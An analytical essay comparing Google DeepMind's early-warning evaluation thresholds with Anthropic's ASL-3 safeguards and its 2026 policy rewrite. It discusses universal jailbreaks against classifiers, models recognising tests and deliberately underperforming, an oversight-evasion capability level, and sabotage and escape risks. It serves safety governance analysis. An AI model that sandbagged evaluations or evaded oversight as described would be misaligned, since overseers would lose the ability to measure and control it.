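In 2024, a model reached the first AI research level if it could accelerate research. Now a model reaches it only after people have used it to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up. By then the next models are already arriving faster, so any useful warning has to come from an alert set below that level.

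### The 2024 rule on when to test

Google planned "early warning evaluations", each with a pass threshold below the critical capability level (CCL). It aimed to run them after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the training that follows pretraining. Google roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

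The pass mark depended on the interval between rounds of tests, which was a sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning. Google wanted to be confident that a model would pass the tests before it came within one interval of the CCL. If a model did not pass, the company could infer that it was more than one interval away and that the next round would take place before it reached the CCL.

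This buffer covered the gap between tests but left no time to build a safeguard. If a model passed an early-warning test before the safeguards were ready, Google would pause further development or deployment, or add other protocols, such as more precise tests, so that no model reached a CCL unprotected. Adding protocols is reasonable, since a quick early test should sometimes give a false alarm, but it also lets a company under pressure keep going by testing again.

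### How the interval disappeared

In version 2.0 (February 2025), Google said it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional jump in capability. It also renamed the pass mark an alert threshold. Version 3.0 followed in September 2025. Version 3.1, the latest listed in Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*, came out on 17 April 2026.

Under version 3.1, Google makes a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. After each further round of training, staff compare the model versions' general benchmark scores and other characteristics. They repeat the full assessment if the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier judgement that its risk was acceptable. Google may also test more often, or move the alert threshold, if progress has made the buffer too small.

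There is a good case for this change, because effective compute became a poor guide once developers began to gain much from RL and longer reasoning, and a three-month timetable can miss models. According to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon only two weeks after making its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, widely available. A rule tied to release requires Google to consider each new model, however soon it follows the last.

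But the old rule set numbers that Google could fail to meet, whereas under the new one Google's own staff decide whether an improvement is large enough to require a full assessment. The main trigger is also external release, which comes too late to help against theft or internal misuse. For weapons and cyber risks, version 3.1 requires safeguards on use only when a model is deployed externally, while in 2024 Google said it might pause development itself. Google must still protect the weights during development, though it may accept less security than it recommends if other companies protect similar models no better.

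Version 3.1 added another kind of earlier warning, the tracked capability level (TCL), which marks abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. One TCL concerns weapons, and the other concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second when it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then assesses the risk periodically, including the risk from sensitive internal uses.

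### How large the buffer has to be

A model may cross the alert threshold the day after a test, so the buffer has to cover everything that happens from then until the safeguard works. If ability grows at a steady exponential rate, the required buffer is:

B = e × 2^((i + t + s) / d)

Here i is the interval between tests, t is the time the tests take, s is the time needed to build the safeguard, and d is the time ability takes to double, all in months. The factor e is the elicitation gap, the ratio of what the most skilled users can get a model to do to what the testers got it to do. The alert threshold should be no higher than the dangerous level divided by B.

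The figures in the next table are illustrative and do not come from Google. They are based on six months between tests, twelve months to build a safeguard, instant testing and no elicitation gap. Ability is measured by time horizon, and the dangerous level is arbitrarily set at tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours.

| Time horizon doubles every | Growth between tests (6 months) | Growth until the safeguard is ready (18 months) | Highest safe alert threshold |
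|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 6-fold | 6.7 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 23-fold | 1.8 hours |
| 89 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2024 | 4.2-fold | 71-fold | 34 minutes |

Faster progress increases the required buffer disproportionately because the doubling time is in the exponent. Testing time and the elicitation gap also increase it. With a four-month doubling time, a month of testing and a twofold elicitation gap raise the buffer from 23-fold to about 54-fold.

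Building safeguards early would reduce the buffer more than testing more often. With a four-month doubling time, monthly tests would cut it from 23-fold to about 10-fold, while keeping the six-month interval but having the safeguard ready beforehand would cut it to 2.8-fold. Yet Google says it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, and that it may choose the specific measures only when a model reaches a level. Much of s would then come after the alarm. Google also describes its alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the CCLs, which fits a small buffer better than a 23-fold one.

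With a very wide buffer, such as an alert at 1.8 hours, models far below the dangerous level would trigger alerts, and staff who see several harmless ones may stop taking them seriously. Under Google's policy, if a model passes the threshold but remains distant from the CCL and its risk is acceptable, Google may move the threshold. This corrects a badly placed threshold, but repeated often enough it would eliminate the buffer.

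### The elicitation gap

Testers can underestimate a model because they have less time or skill than its eventual users. A user may connect it to better software, let it reason for longer or, with access to the weights, train it further. Software alone made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. In 2024 Google already counted any ability that someone could foreseeably add by fine-tuning or extra software as part of a model's capabilities. Its testers try to make such additions themselves.

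Google treats AI research differently from weapons. Its weapons tests need to be conservative because outsiders may try harder than its testers to get a model's help. But Google does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort than it does into using its models for AI research, so it can look at how much they speed up its own work, alongside formal tests. That speedup is probably the best evidence available, although Google can measure it only after the model is in use.

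A model can also widen the gap by behaving differently when it recognises a test. Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on awareness of testing and deliberate underperformance. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, lists much higher awareness of testing among the report's main findings, but finds mixed evidence on how much it affected the results. A wider safety buffer is of limited use here, because nobody knows how large e would be for a model that was deliberately underperforming.

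### The alerts from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the model passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but did not reach the critical capability level (CCL). Google thought a revision might reach it within the next few months and sped up work on safeguards. MIT's AI Agent Index lists the evidence behind the wider assessment, including an internal set of cyber tasks and RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Google concluded that the model did not reach the CCLs for autonomy, uplift (help to attackers) or the kind of reasoning that deception requires.

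The second alert concerned Deep Think, which reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025). Deep Think belongs to the same model series but spends more computation on reasoning before it answers, so a timetable based only on pretraining compute could easily have missed it.

Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports another cyber alert. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' documents, notes in its *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* that the model was stronger at cyber tasks than its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. Google had found that Gemini 3 Pro also reached the alert threshold, and it judged both models to be below the CCL.

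The assessment changed with Gemini 4 Argon. Google's report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, states that without safeguards the company "cannot rule out" the model approaching three levels: the cyber CCL, the weapons CCL as it applies to biological information, and the TCL for stealth and situational awareness. Google added safeguards, including a system for monitoring AI agents. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google withheld Argon from the public when it announced the model on 30 September 2026. The first users were trusted cyber defenders in the Fairwind programme. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* adds that Google was still adjusting its guardrails in response to early testers.

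Argon's announcement came almost seventeen months after the Gemini 2.5 Pro card. If preparation really began with the alert, Google had enough time to build a safeguard that takes a year. It still needed to restrict the release, but while it finished the work, it could give the model to defenders, who benefit from the same skills that attackers want.

It is less clear what Argon triggered. An alert means that a model may be approaching a CCL, so "cannot rule out" approaching one does not establish whether Argon has reached it. This matters because at a CCL Google requires a safety case and recommends Security Level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Mowshowitz thinks the leading companies' practical decisions have been reasonable so far. But he objects that they increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgement, which he thinks works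 only in a company with a strong safety culture.

The AI research level raises a similar problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although models were automating some components. Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said when announcing Carbon soon afterwards that researchers and models were working "hand in hand to advance capabilities faster". Both statements can be true, but the CCL gives no figure for how much acceleration counts as substantial.

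Google makes these judgements internally. Frontierrisk welcomes the tracked levels and stronger security in version 3.1 but finds its new section on governance thin and external accountability limited. In August 2026 the Russian technology site iXBT relayed a Quartz report that Google was moving the 90 people who assess its models for weapons and other risks from DeepMind to Global Affairs, its lobbying and public policy unit (*Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, 2026). Several of them worried about their independence and their access to the developers. Helen King, who leads the team and helped to lead work on the original framework, said the team's work, access and staffing would stay the same.

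### The continuity assumption

Any buffer works only if the next model's capabilities don't jump past it. Rohin Shah, who helped develop the 2024 framework, and colleagues at Google DeepMind stated this assumption in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), which version 3.1 cites for its safeguards. The assumption, which they call approximate continuity, is that general AI capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps if inputs such as computing power and research effort rise fairly gradually.

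They rely on this assumption because trying a safety method on one model after another lets developers find and fix its flaws only if each model is not too different from the last. They think that if a single step led from chatbots to a system that made all human economic work obsolete, developers would very likely fail to foresee some serious problem. They support the assumption by observing that AI progress has not looked that discontinuous.

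The assumption relates capability to inputs, not to calendar time. If AI systems take over much of AI research, a year's worth of research might take a month. Capability could then remain continuous in the paper's sense, while a test every six months missed most of the change. Google's 2024 rule suited the assumption in this respect because it called for a test each time a measured input had grown by a fixed factor. Version 3.1 relies instead on staff noticing a material change in the finished model.

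Other developments would make the assumption itself false. A new training method might produce a large gain from little extra compute. An ability might appear only once several skills are all good enough, as Du and colleagues' results on loss thresholds suggest can happen. A discovery in elicitation could also make an already tested model much more capable without any new training.

The forecasting record provides much stronger evidence of continuous progress in broad measures, such as loss and Epoch's index, than in particular skills, where scores on tests such as ARC-AGI-3 have jumped within months. Shah and colleagues claim continuity only for general capabilities, but most CCLs describe what a model can do in one field. Google can reduce this mismatch by setting alerts for each skill that an attack requires, such as finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and moving through a network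 undetected. Even if a model acquired the last missing skill suddenly, the tests would already have detected the others.

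## Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, written in 2023 and switched on in 2025

Until Gemini 4 Argon, Google's early-warning tests mostly led it to prepare faster. Anthropic had already gone further by releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards it had first promised 20 months earlier, when none of its models needed them.

### The promise of 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) modelled its safety levels loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. Models at that level show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to help an attacker much more than a search engine would.

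A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk that someone would deliberately cause a catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would also reach ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, which Anthropic defined as passing half of a list of tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. An ability counted even if it took extra training to bring out, as long as that training cost less than 1 percent as much as the original run, because someone who stole the weights could do the same training.

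For such a model, Anthropic made separate promises about theft and misuse. Before training it, the company would secure its systems well enough that criminals, terrorists and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights, and even a state could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic would let people use the model, inside or outside the company, only if leading experts had spent at least many dozens of hours on each dangerous subject and failed to get seriously useful help from the protected version. It would also run automated checks for misuse, keep logs for at least 30 days and quickly fix any weaknesses discovered.

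The company expected these to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two, which turned out to be a good forecast.

Anthropic would test for ASL-3 abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model narrowly avoided triggering one test, its effective compute would still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level at the next. This margin allowed training to continue while staff ran the tests. If a test triggered before the security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

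### The looser rules of 2024

The sixfold buffer was hard to apply because nobody knew how much compute separated a given test result from a dangerous ability. In the public log of its policy, Anthropic (2026) lists where it had fallen short by October 2024. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step. In one field, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer and relied on rough predictions instead.

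Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The three days hardly matter, but the testing schedule depended on the buffer that was missing.

Version 2.0, which took effect that month, dropped the buffer and extended the testing interval from three months to six, because frequent rounds had left teams too little time to improve their methods. It also replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue from all the evidence that a model was far enough below each threshold. The table compares the first version with version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which was in force when Opus 4 came out.

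| Provision | September 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full tests | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of better fine-tuning and elicitation |
| Safety margin | Sixfold | "Sufficiently far" below the threshold, with no figure |
| Misuse | Experts fail to get seriously useful help | Safeguards withstand persistent attempts at misuse |
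| Theft by non-state groups | Unlikely to succeed | Highly protected against most attackers |
| Theft by states | Possible only at significant expense | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic are out of scope |

Most of these changes gave Anthropic more discretion. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside comparison of the first two versions, adds that the first version's promise of "containment" covered a model's own escape as well as theft, though it barely covered escape at ASL-3, and that the second version dealt only with security.

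Requiring Anthropic to make a case tightened the policy in one respect. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it and apply the stronger safeguards. Under the 2023 rules, a triggered test had led first to a pause and an inquiry into whether the test was too cautious.

In October 2024, seven months before it switched on the safeguards, Anthropic also published non-binding plans for them. The plans included classifiers, after-the-fact monitoring, rules for trusted users and tighter control of the model weights.

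### The decision on Claude Opus 4

By 2025 the most important threshold was CBRN-3, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released before Opus 4, was far enough below this level to need only the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards, but it had improved on some tasks used as proxies for weapons work. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to protect its next most advanced model at ASL-3 even if it had not yet established that this was necessary. It wanted to be prepared before the policy required it to act, and it expected to need practice.

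Anthropic announced the activation on 22 May 2025, as Crouse reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). Claude Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3, but it had not shown that the model had crossed the threshold. It reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if further tests allowed. Anthropic released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

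Because the safeguards already existed, a false alarm would only waste some computing power and staff time and cause some mistaken refusals. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic would have delayed releasing a finished model while it completed its safeguards.

### Blocking misuse

The misuse safeguards are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably defeat a system's defences. Anthropic had consulted biosecurity specialists, who stressed that making a weapon takes long, skilled work that often fails. An attacker would need a model's help many times, so a jailbreak that extracts a single fact matters much less than one that works on every question.

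The main barrier is a set of classifiers, which are language models trained to recognise harmful exchanges. Anthropic first wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses into prohibited, clearly permitted, and possibly legitimate but relevant to weapons. It used the constitution to generate artificial requests and answers of each type, then trained the classifiers on them. The classifiers check the user's messages and the model's answers in real time, and can block an answer. At launch they covered only biological weapons, although the ASL-3 threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

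Sharma and colleagues had published tests of the method in January 2025, in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They offered rewards to people who could break an early version by getting the model to answer ten forbidden questions. None of the 183 participants found one technique that worked on all ten, despite spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. But this version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the team built a lighter one and tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86 percent of the time against the unprotected model and 4.4 percent against the protected one. The lighter version raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

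The long human test and the low figures for added computation thus come from different versions. When Anthropic opened the lighter version to public attack for about a week in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak. Before the launch of Opus 4, further testing and a bounty programme found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic says it remedied. It reported fewer false alarms than in the research phase and described the added computation only as "moderate". The evidence supports the claim that attacks became much harder, but doesn't establish that a patient group of experts would fail.

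Anthropic planned for some failures. Slower monitoring systems examine conversations afterwards, and Anthropic offers outside researchers money for reporting jailbreaks. When someone finds one, a model generates many variants of it and Anthropic trains a classifier to block them, aiming to finish within days or weeks. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need, such as some biology researchers, can get exemptions from particular blocks.

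An adviser to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, believes researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on them to resist jailbreaks. Without something like it, the adviser says, Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection. Much of the work was coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the product and keep them cheap to run, other staff had to handle complaints and requests for exemptions, and the cloud companies that also sell Claude had to apply the same rules. The adviser helped run this effort and so is not a neutral judge, but remains unsure whether the result was worth all the attention it received.

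### Protecting the weights

ASL-3 security involved more than 100 new controls. To access the weights, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Company computers run only approved software. Anthropic had expected the standard to require 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks, and at activation 5.2 percent did.

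The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are large files, a low limit makes them slow to steal. If they filled one terabyte, for example, a thief could copy them in about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but would need more than 11 days at a megabyte per second, which would give the security team time to notice. This control was one of the main protections and was already running at activation, but Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and expected them to become low enough for this purpose only over time.

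Anthropic had also narrowed the standard on 14 May, eight days before the announcement. Until then, the standard had expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded every insider whom a state had compromised and all sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The company still promised protection against employees without such access.

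Anthropic argued that the main biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to cause this. It also argued that only a few employees could steal the weights, so they add little to the overall risk. The first argument is plausible, but the activation report also explains that stolen weights would give attackers the lasting, unmonitored access that the misuse safeguards are meant to prevent, and one capable employee could steal them.

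The timing makes it harder to believe that the change was purely a correction. According to the same adviser, some staff had believed that Anthropic was aiming to stop even skilled employees with authorised access, which would have been unrealistic in the time available. If so, the deadline and the standard may have influenced each other. The adviser thinks the target helped the company build up its security team, but worries that it drew effort away from ordinary improvements that would have protected against many more kinds of attack.

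The timing also shifted. In 2023 Anthropic promised to have the security in place before it trained an ASL-3 model. In 2025 it activated the standard as part of the launch of Opus 4, after the model had been trained and tested. Many individual controls had been running since at least October 2024, so the weights had some protection, but the formal standard came late for a risk that begins during training.

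### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high, a position it later called a "zone of ambiguity". In its policy, it had expected a "substantial period" of such uncertainty, during which it would apply the stronger safeguards anyway.

The ambiguity comes from the available tests. Sets of biology questions are quick and cheap to run, but by 2025 leading models were outperforming experts on tests of biological knowledge, laboratory planning and troubleshooting. Once every new model scores well, a high score can no longer show whether a model would help a novice make a weapon or merely knows a lot of biology.

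A trial with people in a real laboratory comes much closer to answering the question, but it takes months. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The trial began five weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4, which was among the models participants could use. The results appeared in February 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic had needed to decide, and by then the company had released Opus 4.6.

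### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use AI tools, which included the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught them the methods. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

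The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of 77 did so with AI (5.2 percent) and five of 76 without it (6.6 percent), so there was no sign of a benefit. But with only nine successes, the comparison is very imprecise, and the results are compatible with AI having cut the success rate by three quarters or raised it about 2.6-fold.

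Other results favoured the AI group. Its members had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. They also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers also broke the work into 22 smaller steps, and in 21 of them more people in the AI group succeeded.

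After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is about 86 percent. This suggests that mid-2025 AI models probably gave novices modest help, and that a very large average effect on a single task is unlikely.

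The trial was too small for its purpose. Its designers expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, a trial would need around 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

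The test conditions also differ from Anthropic's threshold, which concerns attackers with funding and up to a year to work. The participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory. Their job was easier because they did not have to obtain materials or set up a workspace, but they were also not allowed to study at home, which made it harder. The policy also does not define how large an increase would count as "significant" help, so even a precise estimate of 1.4 would not have shown whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

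### What the trial can show about later models

The trial provides a baseline for mid-2025 models and good evidence that scores on written tests can greatly overstate how much a model helps a beginner. Novices often can't spot a wrong answer or ask a better question the way experts can. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique and the look of healthy cells are easier to learn by watching. A developer with a more capable model has reason to expect some of the gap between test scores and help to beginners to persist.

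The trial does not establish an upper limit on what later models can do, because some of the obstacles were specific to the models and users of the time. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, problems that better models could eliminate. In the AI group, 40 percent never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, but better software or more practice could reduce that share. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems had already cut errors in sequence analysis since the trial, and they warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

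The trial also cannot show whether Anthropic's safeguards work, because participants used models without the classifiers. A modest benefit from unguarded models makes it less likely that Opus 4 posed a grave danger in 2025. But Anthropic did not have this result when it released the model, and it had already seen each new version do better on the related tests. Since the safeguards were available and their drawbacks were moderate, activating them was sensible even if they turn out to have been unnecessary for Opus 4.

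### The safeguards since activation

Anthropic concluded in 2026 that ASL-3 had proved feasible, and reported that it had been improving the safeguards since activating them. Some other companies have introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic completed an internal report on how changes to its data-retention rules could strengthen the safeguards, since staff can investigate a past conversation only if the company has kept it. The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gave the safety levels a smaller place, and version 3.4, in force since July, covers them in an appendix.

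The ambiguity now affects AI research as well as weapons. Under version 2.2, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic would need ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. In the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which report on each model's tests, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out this ability with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but in February 2026 it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

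## Anthropic's higher safety levels and the 2026 rewrite of its policy

Anthropic could activate ASL-3 in 2025 because it had described the level in some detail 20 months earlier. It never described ASL-4 or ASL-5 in similar detail. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, dropped its promise to pause if safeguards were late, and stopped planning future safeguards as numbered levels.

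### Why ASL-4 stayed blank

Anthropic wrote that the commitments in its 2023 policy mainly concerned "future more powerful versions of Claude" and did not change its existing products. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 but deliberately left the higher levels undefined, because the models that would need them were several generations away. Anthropic hoped to define those levels once it better understood what such models could do.

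Waiting for evidence makes sense as long as the company defines the tests before it needs them. The first version of the policy therefore committed Anthropic to defining the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. For example, it would need tests for ASL-4 by the time it had an ASL-3 model.

Anthropic withdrew that promise in version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, 52 days before it announced ASL-3 protection for Claude Opus 4. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into groups, so tying them to levels would add needless complexity. The company promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The explanation is reasonable, since a model may be close to a dangerous level in biology and far from one in AI research. But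 the change removed a commitment to produce a set of tests by a known point, and Anthropic can complete a review without producing anything.

In version 2.1, Anthropic added a capability threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme to develop weapons. It also split its AI research threshold in two, with a lower one for automating entry-level work and an upper one for dramatically accelerating progress. However, the policy still did not set out the safeguards that crossing the thresholds would require. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, note that Anthropic never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards.

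People generally took ASL-4 to mean protecting the model weights from states. RAND, an American research institute, ranks the security of model weights from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5. SL4 should protect the weights from the ordinary operations of leading state hacking units, and SL5 from their top-priority operations too. Williams and Freund treat Anthropic's ASL-4 security standard as equivalent to SL4.

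### The promise to pause and its exceptions

In October 2024, Anthropic opened version 2.0 of the policy by calling it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless there are measures to keep the risk acceptable. It repeated the sentence in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

Many readers thought that Anthropic had committed to pause whenever its safeguards were late. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a hostile essay written after the rewrite, calls the pause the only commitment in the 2023 policy that bound the company, and dismisses the rest as process. Williams and Freund, who are much friendlier to Anthropic, agree that the company gave this impression and failed to correct it. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version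 3.0, also agrees and accepts that the company is responsible for the misunderstanding, but says he always saw the policy as a first draft.

The promise always had an exception, which Anthropic widened in 2024.

| Version | When Anthropic could relax its own restrictions |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | In an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it |
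| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | If another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No exception, because there is no longer a general promise to pause |

The second exception covered a far more common situation than the first, since it required only a competitor less careful than Anthropic, not a malicious actor. Anthropic did attach the condition that it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the danger. This partly addressed an earlier criticism. *Responsible Scaling*, a review of the policy's first version by the policy institute IAPS, had objected that Anthropic mentioned talking to governments only in the emergency case.

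Williams and Freund conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle. They read the text correctly, but Anthropic put the promise to pause in the opening sentence and the exception in a footnote. Readers who thought the pause was binding were relying on the part Anthropic had chosen to emphasise.

### The case for version 3.0

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026. To explain the change, it first argued that it had been able to afford the ASL-3 safeguards, but thought the stronger ones that came next might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It quoted RAND, which describes the SL5 security level as "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 in a way that was easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

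Karnofsky says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within about two years. He didn't think the company could protect its models' weights from states by then unless it paused, possibly for years, or released the models only in very limited settings.

The RAND quotation makes this part of the argument look stronger than it is. RAND was describing SL5, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for both new biological weapons and automated AI research. Karnofsky may be right that SL4 was also out of reach in the time available. But if Anthropic could have reached it by pausing, SL4 was burdensome rather than impossible, and an if-then commitment is meant to make a developer pause in that situation. The argument does show that Anthropic had promised a safeguard without knowing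 what it would take to provide it.

Anthropic thinks a pause would be a mistake because the total risk depends on what every developer does. If one developer stops to build safeguards while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the developer that stopped loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

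Anthropic had once hoped to avoid this problem by showing its evidence to governments and competitors when a model crossed a threshold, so that they would adopt the same safeguards. But its test results on biological weapons were ambiguous, which weakened its public case, and American policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic paused alone in these conditions, it would look deluded and help its competitors recruit staff and raise money. He also thinks a company in the lead is more persuasive when it calls for everyone to stop than one that has fallen behind.

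These are good reasons not to promise an unconditional pause, but less convincing reasons to drop the old promise, because since 2024 the exception had allowed Anthropic to continue if a less careful competitor was about to overtake it.

The last step, about incentives, explains why Anthropic did not wait and use the exception. If finding that a model has crossed a threshold would stop the company's main work, everyone involved has a reason to find that it hasn't. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure of this kind, though he does not believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions because of it. He also saw an effect on preparation, because the aims of ASL-4 were so remote that staff could either gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope the threshold was far off. Williams and Freund add that the exception would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that it was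 adding little to the danger even when it was adding a lot.

The incentive argument is the strongest of the three, and it applies to any developer that faces burdensome requirements once a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic wrote its rule early, but the commercial pressure remained and seems to have shifted to the measurement that triggers the rule. Deciding on responses in advance still makes sense, but this pressure is a reason to have someone else do the measuring or to attach a less burdensome response to the first warning.

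### Karnofsky's test for a good goal

Karnofsky concludes from this experience that public goals for AI safety work best when they are ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. By "robustly beneficial" he means that they will still look worth the effort after circumstances change.

Karnofsky says that resistance to jailbreaks under ASL-3 was both ambitious and achievable. ASL-3 security was either ambitious or achievable, but not both, depending on whether it had to stop skilled insiders. The goals for the higher levels, he says, were not close to achievable. He compares this to a race, in which a runner trying to beat a personal record will probably run faster than one trying to beat the world record.

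He is less sure that even the successes were robustly beneficial. For example, making a model very hard to jailbreak on a few topics may be less useful than making it fairly hard to jailbreak on many.

The test is useful for getting work done, but it changes what a goal means. The old policy based its safeguards on what it would take to keep the risk low. Under Karnofsky's test, a company chooses the most valuable of the things it can do. It could meet every goal and still be running an unacceptable risk. Karnofsky accepts this, since he never believed that voluntary policies could keep the risk low by themselves.

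### What replaced the safety levels

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The table follows version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons: a model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
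| New kinds of weapons: a model can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security at about SL4 |
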